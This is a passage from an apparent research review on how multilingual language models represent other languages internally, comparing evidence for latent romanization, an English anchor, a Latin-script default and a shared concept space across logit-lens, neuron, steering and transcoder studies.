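However, the selection method could hide a resemblance to English. Neuron C in the first example is active on 60% of English tokens and only 6% of Hindi and Russian ones. Suppose it responds to Latin letters, and romanizing the Hindi and Russian raises its activity to 50% in both. Its entropy would rise from 0.57 to 1.09, so it would no longer count as associated with any language. The measured overlap with English would then be zero, even though a neuron that had counted as English is active on half of the romanized Hindi tokens.

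Although the English text was the same in every run, Verma and colleagues found some English neurons that passed the selection only when the other languages were in their native scripts. Replacing these neurons' activations with Hindi averages raised English perplexity by 50% in Llama-3.2-1B and to about five times its normal value in Gemma-2-2B, but lowered it by 18% in Llama-3-8B. The neurons may have dropped out because romanized text started to activate them, or because changes elsewhere pushed them out of the lowest 1%.

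Karne's baselines avoid this problem because they include all active features. In Gemma-3-27B, unrelated Serbian and English sentences had an average similarity of 0.164 when the Serbian was in Latin script and 0.159 when it was in Cyrillic. The difference was less than 0.02 in all five models. Latin script therefore hardly brings Serbian closer to English. This supports Verma and colleagues' conclusion better than their own overlap figures do, but the evidence comes from one language with a standard Latin spelling, so romanized Hindi or Arabic could behave differently.

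### Reading a script and writing it

Both studies classify activations by the script of the text that the model reads, but latent romanization concerns the forms that appear inside a model while it prepares to write. Karne's measurements provide little evidence about this, because they come from the end of a finished sentence, where the model has no partly written word to complete.

The measurements by Verma and colleagues come somewhat closer to testing for latent romanization. A language model predicts the next token at every position, even in text it is given, so their Devanagari data include many positions where the model is predicting a Devanagari token. But the lens showed romanized pieces at only a minority of steps, and any one piece, such as "aza", is rare, so a unit that represents one would be far below the activity cutoffs. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence against latent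 romanization.

High overlap in the Serbian study is equally weak evidence for it, because features for a word's meaning or sound would be active in both scripts whether or not the model ever formed a Latin spelling. The similarity between scripts did fall sharply near the output of Gemma-3-27B, much as it fell with depth in the Llama model that Gurgurov and colleagues probed. That would fit with the model choosing the script late, although Karne treats the fall as only suggestive.

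A more direct comparison would start with features that are active when a model reads "darwaza" in Latin letters but not when it reads दरवाजा. Researchers could then check whether those features become active partway through writing दरवाजा, and whether they do so more than the Latin-only features for unrelated words. If they did, the model would be using something specific to the Latin spelling while writing Devanagari. If only the features common to both spellings were active, the simpler explanation would be a representation of sound or meaning that belongs to neither script.

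## Performance on romanized text and explanations for the romanized forms

Saji and colleagues suggest that latent romanization, a romanized step inside the model, could explain why some English-centric models do better on Indian languages when the text is in Latin letters. But other tests have found large drops in performance on romanized text, and neither result shows what a model does internally while it writes Devanagari or Georgian.

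### Training on romanized text

In *RomanSetu* (2024), Husain, Dabre and colleagues, several of whom later worked on *RomanLens*, tried to improve Llama-2 7B in Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Malayalam. They trained one copy further on web text in native script, with about 500 million words per language, and another on the same text romanized by IndicXlit. They also trained both copies on English so that they wouldn't lose it. They then trained each copy to follow instructions, using 120,000 examples per language in that copy's script.

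Romanization shortened the text considerably. With Llama-2's tokenizer, Hindi went from 7.4 tokens per word to 3.0, and Gujarati from 18.4 to 3.4.

The researchers scored translations with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. To compare the two copies, they converted the romanized output back to native script. They report that romanization raised the average score for translation from English by 8 points. Their summary lists 37.4 for the native-script copy and 46.9 for the romanized one.

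The real gain is probably smaller, because the scores for individual languages average 37.4 and 40.8, a difference of 3.4 points. The summary's figure of 46.9 may be a mistake, since it matches the average for the native-script copy's output after conversion to Latin letters. When both copies' output is compared in Latin letters, which avoids errors from converting back, the romanized copy leads by 6.7 points.

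Results on other tasks varied. After instruction training, the romanized copy was better at summarizing news and at choosing the cause or effect of an event. It was worse at classifying sentiment (82.4 against 88.9) and at answering yes-or-no questions, where its 47% accuracy was below chance.

Husain and colleagues also compared sentence vectors in the original Llama-2. In four of the five languages, the romanized sentence was closer to its English translation than the native-script sentence was. For Hindi, the cosine similarity was 0.50 for romanized text and 0.40 for native script. The researchers take this as a sign that romanized text is better aligned with English. However, the survey by Jayakumar and colleagues describes later work in which adding transliterations raised the similarity of random sentence pairs about as much as that of matching ones. Some of the extra similarity in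 Llama-2 may therefore come from the alphabet rather than from meaning.

### Romanized text in prompts

Further training gives a model time to adapt to romanized text. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Role of Transliteration in In-Context Learning for Low-resource Languages*, tested models without it. They gave six models a few solved examples and then a new item, with the text in native script, in Latin letters or in both. A program called Uroman did the romanization. One task was to find names in a sentence, and another was to identify a sentence's topic:

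| Model | Task | Native script | Latin script | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Names | 66.8 | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | Topics | 37.2 | 21.6 | 48.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Names | 69.5 | 71.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Topics | 50.6 | 33.2 | 48.6 |
| BLOOM-7B | Names | 65.6 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| BLOOM-7B | Topics | 53.5 | 24.3 | 53.2 |

Latin script helped a little with names, which often look alike across languages once they share an alphabet. It badly hurt performance on topics, where the model has to understand the sentence. Llama-2 did best on topics when it had the text in both scripts, so the Latin version seems to have added something the model couldn't get from the native script alone.

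Later models also lose accuracy on romanized text. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) had models sort 3,153 WhatsApp messages sent to a maternal health organization in India into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. The messages were in English, five Indian languages and Nepali. The five strongest models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored on average 1 to 8 points lower on romanized messages than on native-script ones. The largest gap for any language and model was 24 points, in Nepali.

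People who write in Latin letters may also ask different questions, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts into both scripts, and the average gap was still 5.4 points. In another test, using GPT-4o to convert the real romanized messages to native script raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-80B from 70.5 to 78.0, almost the same as its 78.2 on messages originally written in native script. The romanized script, including its irregular spelling, therefore seems to cause most of the loss.

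The cause of errors differed by language. Khullar and colleagues had another model judge whether Qwen3-32B had understood each romanized prompt that it classified wrongly. In the controlled set, misunderstanding accounted for 8% of these errors in Hindi but about 69% in Telugu and Kannada. Even on prompts that it had apparently understood in both scripts, Qwen3-32B scored 3.8 points lower when the text was romanized.

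Models have other problems when they write romanized text. *The Invisible Gap* asked four models to rewrite 142 English conversations in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash included native-script characters in 24 Telugu responses, 19 Kannada responses and 8 Hindi responses, and some responses contained whole paragraphs in Telugu script. Qwen3.5-35B never did this, but it returned the English text unchanged 16 times for Telugu and 19 times for Kannada. GPT-5.5 had almost none of these failures, and native speakers rated its responses 10.7 out of 12 on average.

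Gurgurov and colleagues proposed that Latin script is a general fallback for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini's errors fit poorly with that idea, because it drifted into native script despite instructions to write Latin letters. Still, writing a whole romanized paragraph is a much harder test than having "aza" available for one step, so these failures don't rule out latent romanization.

### Why scores don't reveal a romanized step

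A score on romanized input measures how well a model reads Latin letters in its prompt. A model could score well without forming Latin spellings while it writes another script.

The gains also have simpler explanations, which don't require a model to romanize native text internally. In *RomanSetu*, both copies trained on the same words, but the native-script copy learned them from much longer sequences of characters and bytes. Jayakumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jung and colleagues separated some of the possible causes by training models on text in its original spelling, in Latin letters, in the International Phonetic Alphabet and in a cipher that replaced characters without preserving their sound. Romanization worked best. Jung and colleagues attribute this mainly to the tokenizer, which could form longer tokens that several languages shared.

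Equal scores in both scripts also would not prove that the model converts one into the other, because it could process them differently and still reach the same answer. Verma and colleagues found that changing the script replaces most of the language-associated units, which fits partly separate processing better than a single shared code.

Lower performance on romanized text is equally weak evidence against latent romanization, because a model's internal form could be regular even though users' spellings vary. A model might produce "darwaza" internally and still misread "darvaja" in a message.

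Performance scores therefore can't explain why the Latin pieces appear. Unless the lens alone produces them, the main possible explanations are romanized text in the training data, a code for sound, and the large number of tokens that native script needs.

### Romanized text in the training data

Many people write Hindi in Latin letters online, so a model trained on web text probably learns both "darwaza" and दरवाजा for the same word. When it is about to write that word, it may favor both spellings and select a script only near the output. The lens would then show pieces of a Latin spelling that the model has learned.

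Husain and colleagues suspected that Llama-2 had seen some romanized text in training. In their tests before any further training, the model translated romanized and native-script text into English about equally well, scoring 22.5 points on each, which fits this suspicion. But both scores are low, and names and English loanwords could account for some of the romanized score.

Benton and colleagues counted romanized sentences in MADLAD-400, a large multilingual collection of web text that comes in a noisy version and a cleaned one:

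| Language | Noisy version | Cleaned version |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 22.6 million | 1.2 million |
| Telugu | 4.4 million | 269,100 |
| Malayalam | 3.5 million | 77,300 |
| Tamil | 3.4 million | 142,700 |
| Bengali | 1.3 million | 12,000 |
| Kannada | 766,000 | 10,100 |
| Gujarati | 688,400 | 5,400 |

These counts could be too high or too low. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an audit of web collections, found that portions labelled as romanized mostly contained other languages or no language at all. The "romanized Japanese" in a collection called mC4 included Spanish, French, English and Portuguese. But companies that build such collections usually discard text if software can't confidently identify its language, which removes a lot of genuine romanized text. The counts also don't show how much romanized text was in the training data of Llama-2 or Gemma-2.

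Even so, the amount of romanized text differs enough between languages for a test. Hindi has about 33 times as many romanized sentences as Gujarati in the noisy version and more than 200 times as many in the cleaned one. Latent romanization should therefore be much more common in Hindi than in Gujarati if exposure drives it. Saji and colleagues found it in both languages and in Georgian. They report that its strength varies by language but don't explain why.

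A stronger test would control the training data directly. Public romanized text was once so scarce that *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (2023), a project on identifying Indian languages, had to generate its own. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) has since released training text in 22 Indian languages, with romanized versions for twelve of them. The romanized versions are about a tenth the size of the native ones. Someone could filter out any other romanized text, then train two small models on this release, one with the romanized versions and one without. If the lens showed as many romanized pieces in both models, this explanation would be wrong.

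### A code for sound

A model may instead represent how a word sounds, in a form not tied to any script. The earlier two-number example showed how the lens could display such a state as Latin letters. In that case, "aza" would appear because it is the closest available token to the sound, even if the model had never seen "darwaza" in Latin letters.

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) found direct evidence that at least one Llama model, the small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, represents sound. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, they trained a linear probe to identify the sounds of an English word from its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they used random vectors instead.

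They then used the probe's directions to change a word's vowel in the model:

e′ = e + c(μ − ξ)

Here e is the word's embedding, ξ is the direction for its own vowel, μ is the direction for another vowel, and c sets the strength of the change. When the researchers asked for rhymes with "leet" and increased c, the model's answers changed from words with the vowel of "leet" to words with the vowel of "let", so the model uses these directions when it rhymes.

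Activation patching also identified one attention head in layer 12 that was especially important for rhyming. McLaughlin and colleagues decoded its output with the logit lens and found tokens with similar sounds in several scripts. For "plush", the tokens included the Arabic letter for "sh". For "clean", they included a Hindi token pronounced "een", and for "grab", a Japanese token pronounced "bu".

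This supports an assumption behind the two-number example, that tokens for the same sound in different scripts have similar rows in the unembedding matrix. For each rhyming word, the head's output favored similar-sounding tokens from more than one script. But the task was to find English rhymes, and nobody has shown that the same head is active when the model writes Hindi.

The speech model Whisper provides weaker evidence, since it takes audio as input. When Shim and colleagues steered it towards Latin letters, it produced sound-based spellings in Korean and Greek as well as Japanese. A letter-by-letter romanization of one Korean phrase is "gajcugo issda", but the model wrote "gachugo itda", which is closer to the pronunciation. It wrote several Greek vowels that have merged in modern speech all as "i".

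Some of Whisper's output also suggests memorized spellings. When transcribing Japanese speech, the steered model wrote the English spellings "Hong Kong" and "victoria harbour" rather than the phonetic "honkon" and "bikutoria haabaa". Sound and familiar spellings could both contribute to the romanized forms in text models too.

Greek could help show whether the romanized forms come from learned spellings or from sound. People who write Greek informally in Latin letters sometimes use "h" for η because the two letters look alike, although η is pronounced "i". If the lens often showed "h" where a model was about to write η, the model would have to be using a learned spelling, because the sound alone would give "i".

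A more general test would train a probe to identify sounds in the layers where romanized pieces appear, then apply it to new words. If the probe could not recover the sounds at steps where the lens shows "aza", that would count against the sound explanation. Researchers could also change one of the sounds, as McLaughlin and colleagues did for rhymes. If the sound explanation is right, both the Latin piece in the lens and the Devanagari sign that follows should change. If only the Latin piece changed, a shared code for sound could not explain the link between them.

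### A bridge between few tokens and many

The third explanation concerns token fertility, the average number of tokens used per word. English needs little more than one, while many other languages need several. Saji and colleagues suggest that romanized forms may help a model compensate for this difference.

They don't describe a mechanism in detail, but "darwaza" suggests one. The English word "door" is a single token, while Llama-2 writes दरवाजा one sign at a time, in six steps. Partway through, the model has to keep track of what is left to write. A Latin piece such as "aza" covers three signs at once, so it could serve as a compact plan for the rest of the word.

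Latin spellings fall between English and native script in length, and Husain and colleagues measured 3.0 tokens per Hindi word for them. Romanized pieces also become more common towards the end of a word, which led Saji and colleagues to the idea of a bridge. But the same rise would occur if the model's confidence in the word simply increased, so it isn't specific evidence for a bridge. Saji and colleagues present the idea only as a possibility that needs more research.

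The fertility and training-data explanations make opposite predictions for Hindi and Gujarati. Gujarati should show more latent romanization than Hindi if fertility is the cause, since it needs about two and a half times as many Llama-2 tokens per word, but less if the cause is exposure to romanized text, since far less of that text is online in Gujarati. A fair comparison would count words with a romanized match at any generation step and correct for chance matches, because Gujarati words take more steps and many of those steps produce only part of a character.

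Changing the tokenizer would be a cleaner test. Regmi and colleagues built two Nepali tokenizers, one of which needs about three times as many tokens per word as the other. Researchers could train one model with each tokenizer on the same data. If romanized tokens were just as common in the model that needs fewer tokens, fertility (the number of tokens per word) would not be the cause. Both vocabularies would need to contain the same romanized tokens. Otherwise, the search could find more matches in one model because its vocabulary had more of them.

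### Chinese, Japanese and Korean

Saji and colleagues observed latent romanization in six of seven languages but not in Chinese, and any explanation has to account for this exception. They think the likely reasons are that Chinese has a logographic script, in which characters stand for words or parts of words, and that models have seen a lot of Chinese text.

The first reason is plausible because pinyin often doesn't show which character to write. Soni and Bhattacharyya, in *RoMantra*, found a similar problem when they trained small translation models on romanized text and used another model to restore the native script. For translation from Hindi into Chinese, the score was 22.2 in pinyin but 12.6 after restoration, almost the same as the 12.5 of a model that used native scripts throughout. The measure counts matching words, so scores are hard to compare between pinyin and characters, but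 the restored and native scores are comparable. For translation from Japanese into Hindi, romanization still gave a gain of 1.5 points after the output was restored to Devanagari.

The pinyin in that experiment included tone marks, so even a fairly detailed romanization did little for the final Chinese text. A language model that went from meaning to pinyin to characters would still need the meaning to choose the characters, so going directly from meaning to characters would be simpler.

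Chinese has little latent romanization, possibly because of its ample training data or its logographic script. Russian could help test these explanations because it also has a great deal of text online but uses an alphabetic script. Russian should also have little latent romanization if ample data prevents it, but should resemble Georgian or Hindi if the logographic script is the reason.

Saji and colleagues' counting method may also contribute to the exception. Their test words were simple, and simple Chinese words often have only one or two characters, such as 花 (*hua*, "flower"). If the tokenizer has a token for the whole word, the model writes it in a single step. In the other languages, romanized pieces almost never appeared at the first step of a word, so Chinese might seem exceptional only because its words are short. The search would also miss many romanized pieces if its list kept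 the tone marks, since "huā" is less likely than "hua" to be a token. Counting longer Chinese words and using pinyin without tone marks would address both problems.

All three explanations can accommodate the Chinese result, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Japanese and Korean would be more useful:

| Explanation | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanized training text | Few pieces, because people seldom write whole messages in pinyin | Few pieces, whichever script the word is in | Few pieces |
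| Code for sound | Few pieces if the model chooses characters by meaning | More for words in kana than in kanji | Many pieces, because the script spells out sounds |
| Token fertility | Few pieces for words of one or two tokens | More for words that need more tokens | More for words that need more tokens |

The first row is based on the assumption that romanized Japanese and Korean are rare in training data. The audit's finding about mC4 is consistent with this for Japanese, but one dataset is not enough to establish it.

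Japanese combines kanji, characters of Chinese origin, with kana, which stand for syllables. The word for "flower" can be written 花 in kanji or はな in kana, with the same meaning, sound and Latin spelling (*hana*). A large difference in the lens readings between the two would be evidence that exposure to romanized text is not the only cause. This comparison would not separate the effect of spelling out the sound from the effect of fertility, because the kana version is also longer. Researchers could separate them by comparing kanji and kana words with the same number of tokens.

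Korean would provide the clearest test of whether romanized forms reflect sound or training text. Its alphabet, hangul, represents sounds, but Koreans ordinarily write to one another in hangul rather than Latin letters. If romanized pieces appeared in Korean more often than chance and loanwords would produce, that would support the explanation that they encode sound. Researchers could also test fertility by comparing Korean words that take one token with words of similar length that take several. Neither Saji and colleagues nor Gurgurov and colleagues included Japanese or Korean in their counts.

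## Tests that separate English words from Latin letters

English words and romanized pieces use the same letters, so romanization could account for some of the evidence that models work internally in English. It explains very little of the original evidence for English anchoring, because that evidence came from checking for particular English words, not Latin letters in general. The checks were also made at the start of the answer, where romanized pieces are rare.

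### The Llama-2 experiments

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked in *Do Llamas Work in English?* whether Llama-2 uses English as an internal pivot, translating its input into English, processing it in English and translating the result back. English made up 89.7% of the model's training text and Chinese only 0.13%. They tested the 7B, 13B and 70B versions on the translation, repetition and cloze tasks that Saji and colleagues later adopted. The languages were Chinese, German, French and Russian, with a smaller test on Estonian.

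A token often fits several languages. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore used prompts with one obvious answer. For the Chinese answers, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. For the other languages, they translated this list and removed every word that began with the same token as its English counterpart, such as the French "photographier", which shares the token "photo" with "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

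They then used the logit lens to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the answer in each language, as Saji and colleagues later did. For Chinese and Russian, the sum also includes the first byte of the word, so native script still counts when the tokenizer splits a character into bytes.

In the translation and cloze tasks, neither English nor the target language had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of English then rose sharply, and the target language overtook it only near the end. When the 70B model translated into Chinese, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 of 80. The order was the same for German, French and Russian.

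Repetition in Chinese was the exception, because the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokenizer is responsible. Every Chinese test word had its own token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

### Whether script could explain the result

German and French are the best control for script in this experiment. If Llama-2 merely favored Latin letters, German and French words would benefit as much as English ones, so English should not come first. English could still have an advantage if more tokens are available for it, although adding up all the possible beginnings of a word should reduce that advantage. Romanized output also suggests that the preference is for English, not just Latin letters. When Gemma-2 9B translated into Malayalam or Tamil in Latin letters, English tokens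 still appeared before the romanized ones.

The rule for assigning tokens can count pieces of a romanized word as English. The Russian for "snow", снег, shares no token with the English word because it is in Cyrillic, but its romanized form, "sneg", starts with the same two letters. If the lens showed "s" or "sn" before снег, the sum would count those pieces as English. This can only happen with short beginnings that the two spellings share, so a reading of "flower" before 花 (*hua*) can't be romanized Chinese.

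The gap matters even less because of where the measurement was taken. Wendler and colleagues read the lens at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the first token of its answer. Saji and colleagues found almost no romanized pieces at that step. Each Chinese test word was also a single token, so there was no later step at which a romanized piece could appear.

The romanized counts cover only a model's last ten layers. English dominated the 70B model mostly in earlier layers, where nobody has counted romanized pieces.

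Because of its choice of position, the original experiment also provides no evidence about the later tokens of a word, where romanized pieces are most common.

### The order of English, content and target language

Qian and Scherrer measured the order in which English, the content of a sentence and the target language take effect. In their patching experiment, a vector from a good translation into English could switch a bad translation into another language to English. To find out what the vector contributed, they compared four patches:

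- a vector from the same sentence
- a vector from a different sentence
- the average vector over all the good translations
- the difference between the average good and average bad vectors, which they added to the existing vector instead of replacing it

They scored the output against the correct English translation using chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words. The following table gives the average gain in Gemma-3 4B over 980 cases:

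| Patch | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four patches became effective at layer 16. A vector from a different sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence, so the vector supplied the language, not the content. The gain shows that the model switched to English, not just to Latin letters, since romanized Russian or Chinese would score poorly against an English translation.

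Content began to transfer one layer later. To isolate it, Qian and Scherrer used pairs of translations into the same language, so a patch could improve the content but not change the language. At layer 17, a vector from the same sentence raised the score by 1.8 points, while one from a different sentence lowered it by 2.4. A reading-comprehension test with four possible answers showed a sharper change. When the vector came from the same question in a language the model handled well, accuracy was 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Vectors from other questions never did much better than chance.

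The order was the same in all three models:

| Layer at which each takes effect | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific non-English target | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The first two stages are less distinct in Llama, because English built up gradually from layer 10 to layer 13, where the right sentence already had a small advantage.

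This order doesn't establish that English is a default. The vectors that switched the output to English came from prompts that had asked for English, at the position just after the language's name. Layer 16 is therefore where a request for English takes effect. A model asked for Russian may never pass through the same state.

The results also don't fully separate English from Latin script. Qian and Scherrer describe the early group as widely used languages in Latin script, and it includes a German target as well as English ones. Most switches to other languages began at layers 22 to 24. A model that chose Latin script at layer 16 and a particular language later could produce this grouping. But for languages in different scripts, the researchers dated a switch by counting letters in each script, so for the German pair, English output would count as a switch just as German output would.

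### Lens counts for Norwegian and Russian

The logit lens provides evidence without patching. With it, Qian and Scherrer added up the probabilities of three kinds of token at each layer of Gemma-3 4B: all tokens in a script, such as Latin or Cyrillic; letters that only one of two closely related languages uses, such as Norwegian "æ" and "ø" or Swedish "ä" and "ö"; and function words (short grammatical words) that exist only in English.

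The source language was English in both of these translations:

| Target and tokens counted | Share of probability |
|---|---|
| Nynorsk: Latin script | 50% through layer 15, 56% at layer 16, 81% at layer 17, 94% at layer 19 |
| Nynorsk: English function words | 1.2% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22, 3% at layer 33 |
| Russian: Cyrillic | 5% to 10% through layer 23, 38% at layer 24, 97% at layer 33 |

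Letters specific to Norwegian or Swedish became distinguishable only from layer 24, long after the model began to favor Latin script. The choice between these two Latin-script languages therefore came after the preference for the script.

The Nynorsk figures are more useful for separating English from Latin letters. Nynorsk uses Latin script, so a preference for that script would not favor English words over Nynorsk ones. Yet at layer 22, English function words alone held almost half of the probability.

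However, they may come from the prompt, because the model was translating an English sentence. Translating from Chinese into Nynorsk would remove this doubt. Qian and Scherrer already have such translations in their data, so the same count should be easy to run on them.

The Russian figures are harder to interpret because none of the three counts separates romanized Russian from English words or unrelated fragments. Romanized Russian was probably rare, since these readings also come from the first token of the answer, but confirming that would require a separate count.

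A more direct test would compare two directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Let r be the difference between the average vectors for English and Russian targets, and let v be the Latin-script direction that Gurgurov and colleagues used for steering, scaled to length one. Removing the script direction from r gives:

r′ = r − (r · v)v

If adding r′ still switched Russian output to English, the switch would involve more than a preference for Latin letters. One steering result already suggests that it involves more. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered a Devanagari answer towards Latin script, their published example came out in romanized Hindi, not English, so the model can change the script without changing the language.

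### English words in other Latin-script languages

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the search for English words to open-ended writing. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the model wrote it. The table shows how often it did in two of the models:

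| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% |

Mandarin has about the same rate as the three languages in Latin script. The comparison may understate Mandarin's relative rate, because some matches in those three languages are words spelled the same as in English, such as "water" in Dutch, which can't happen with Chinese words.

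Whether the lens showed an English word depended more on the type of word being written than on its script. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed English words for the nouns "water", "lake" and "sun", but not for grammatical words such as "du" and "le". Aya-23-35B also rarely showed English equivalents of grammatical words. A representation of meaning that lies close to English can explain this difference, because "le" has little meaning of its own, but a preference for Latin letters can't, because "le" and "lac" ("lake") use the same alphabet.

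This seems to conflict with the large share of English function words that Qian and Scherrer found. The source language, the model, or both may explain the difference. Qian and Scherrer translated from English with a Gemma model, and another Gemma model showed the most English in the study by Schut and colleagues.

Schut and colleagues also built steering vectors that pushed the models to write about a topic, such as animals. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language, even when the output was French, German or Dutch. Script can't explain that advantage because all of these languages use Latin letters. The models may represent topics more precisely in English because they were trained on more English text. If so, English vectors could work best even in a space that all the languages share.

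Larger models may rely less on English, but the evidence is mixed. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability of each answer in English with its probability in the language of the prompt. Smaller models favored English in their middle layers, while Gemma 2 27B favored the prompt's language from layer 22 onwards. But Schut and colleagues found English more often in a model of the same family and size than in any other model they tested.

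The tasks may explain this. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the answers in its own language, which makes them easier to produce, as in the repetition task. Schut and colleagues also counted an English word whenever it appeared, even if the native word had a higher probability in most layers.

### Anchors in non-Latin scripts

Models trained on a lot of Japanese don't show a preference for Latin letters, so any such preference isn't fixed across models. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, compared three models with different amounts of Japanese in their training data. Llama-2's training text was 0.1% Japanese. Swallow started from Llama-2 and continued training on text that was 90% Japanese. LLM-jp-3 was trained from scratch on text that was 49% Japanese and 46% English.

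The researchers selected 166 words that Japanese and Chinese write with different characters. When the models translated the French word "préparation" into Chinese (准备), Llama-2's intermediate layers showed the English fragment "prepar", LLM-jp-3's showed the Japanese form 準備, and Swallow's showed both. LLM-jp-3's intermediate form was neither English nor in Latin script, although the model was trained on almost as much English as Japanese and the source word was in Latin letters.

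The method has a weakness that affects words of more than one token. Zhong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of a word's tokens at a given layer:

P(word) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The researchers added each correct token to the text before measuring the probability of the next one. To score "preparation", for instance, they measured the probability of "prepar" and then added it to the text. From the second token on, the model was continuing an English word, so only the first token's probability shows what it favored before the researchers supplied part of the answer. This method also can't detect romanized pieces partway through a native word, because the text never contains a half-finished word in native script.

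The multilingual model Aya-23-8B showed a weaker version of the Japanese effect. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* found Japanese tokens in layers 20 to 27 when the model translated from English into Chinese, but English remained the strongest language. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, which had extra training on Chinese, Chinese tokens dominated most layers during the same task.

These results could reflect a preference for Chinese characters rather than for Japanese, which uses many of them. An earlier version of the Japanese study, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), has the same ambiguity. In its tests, an older LLM-jp model favored Japanese over English in its intermediate layers when the target was Chinese, but English over Japanese when the target was French. The researchers attribute this to similarity between languages. A shared script could also explain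 the result, because Chinese shares characters with Japanese, and French shares the Latin alphabet with English.

Vietnamese could distinguish shared vocabulary from shared script as the explanation, because it has borrowed many words from Chinese, as Japanese has, but uses Latin letters, as English does. If an LLM-jp model could write Vietnamese, Japanese words in its intermediate layers would favor shared vocabulary, and English words would favor shared script.

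Arabic is distant from both English and Japanese. Zhong and colleagues tested Jais, a model trained on 59% English and 29% Arabic, on Arabic sentences with a missing word. They report that on this task, models trained on a mixture of languages mostly used their specialized language in their intermediate layers. The evidence for Arabic is weaker than for Japanese because the researchers couldn't check GPT-4's Arabic translations. The task also used only Arabic, so the model could have just continued in the language of the prompt.

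### Shared features without English

The evidence so far depends on the logit lens or on vectors from particular languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't translate activations into tokens. A cross-layer transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features reproduce what the feed-forward parts of the current and later layers add to the residual stream.

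The researchers trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the training text. They used entropy to measure how widely the five languages shared each feature. Features in the middle layers were the most widely shared, while early and late layers had more language-specific features.

A model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese text, with no English, showed the same pattern. A model can therefore develop features that several languages share without training on English. The result doesn't rule out a special role for Latin script, since half of the text used it. A model trained only on languages in different non-Latin scripts would be a better test of that.

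English still affected how the features developed. As its share of the training text grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84%. A shared space can therefore exist without English, but overlap more with English features when English dominates the training data.

### Three readings of the evidence

Three accounts could explain why Latin letters appear inside these models. The first is an English anchor, in which the model represents its answer in a form close to English, and romanized pieces appear later as it spells out the word. The second is a Latin-script default, in which the model favors Latin letters until something selects another script, and researchers mistake those letters for English. The third is a shared space, in which the intermediate form belongs to no language but appears to because the lens displays the nearest token.

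The following table compares how well they account for the main results:

| Result | English anchor | Latin-script default | Shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| English appears before German or French | Expected | Not explained | Expected if English tokens are nearest |
| English is about as common for Mandarin as for Dutch | Expected | Not explained | Expected if English tokens are nearest |
| "aza" appears partway through दरवाजा | Needs a later spelling stage | Expected | Needs sound as well as meaning |
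| Japanese appears before Chinese in LLM-jp-3 | Needs an anchor that depends on training data | Not explained | Expected if Japanese tokens are nearest |
| English and Chinese lenses show different words for one vector | Not explained | Not explained | Expected |
| English vectors steer topics best | Expected | Not explained | Needs better representations of English text |

A default preference for Latin script is the weakest explanation for English words. It would explain the Latin letters, but not why "flower" appears instead of *hua* or a German word. Verma and colleagues also found near-zero overlap between units for romanized text and units for English, which counts against this explanation, although their selection method could hide some overlap. The preference better explains the romanized pieces and the Latin-script answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave when Gurgurov and colleagues silenced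 ten attention heads. It could affect how a word is spelled without explaining how the model represents the word's meaning.

The English anchor and the shared space are harder to tell apart. Wendler and colleagues combined the two, proposing a space of concepts that lies closer to English because the model saw so much English in training. Their evidence includes a measure of how much an internal vector h resembles the vocabulary as a whole:

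E² = (average squared cosine between h and the token rows) / (average squared cosine among the token rows)

A typical row of the unembedding matrix has an E of about 1. In the 70B model, E stayed near 0.2 until about layer 70, then rose to 0.3. So in the layers where the lens gave English words most of the probability, the vector had little in common with tokens of any language. Later layers may still use the rest of the vector, which the lens can't decode.

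A shared space could look English for the same reason that a sound looked Latin in the earlier two-number example. If the English token's row matches the meaning "flower" slightly better than the Chinese token's row does, the lens shows "flower" until a later layer adds the signal for Chinese. The same vector would look Japanese in a model where the Japanese row matched best, which explains why the apparent language can follow the training data.

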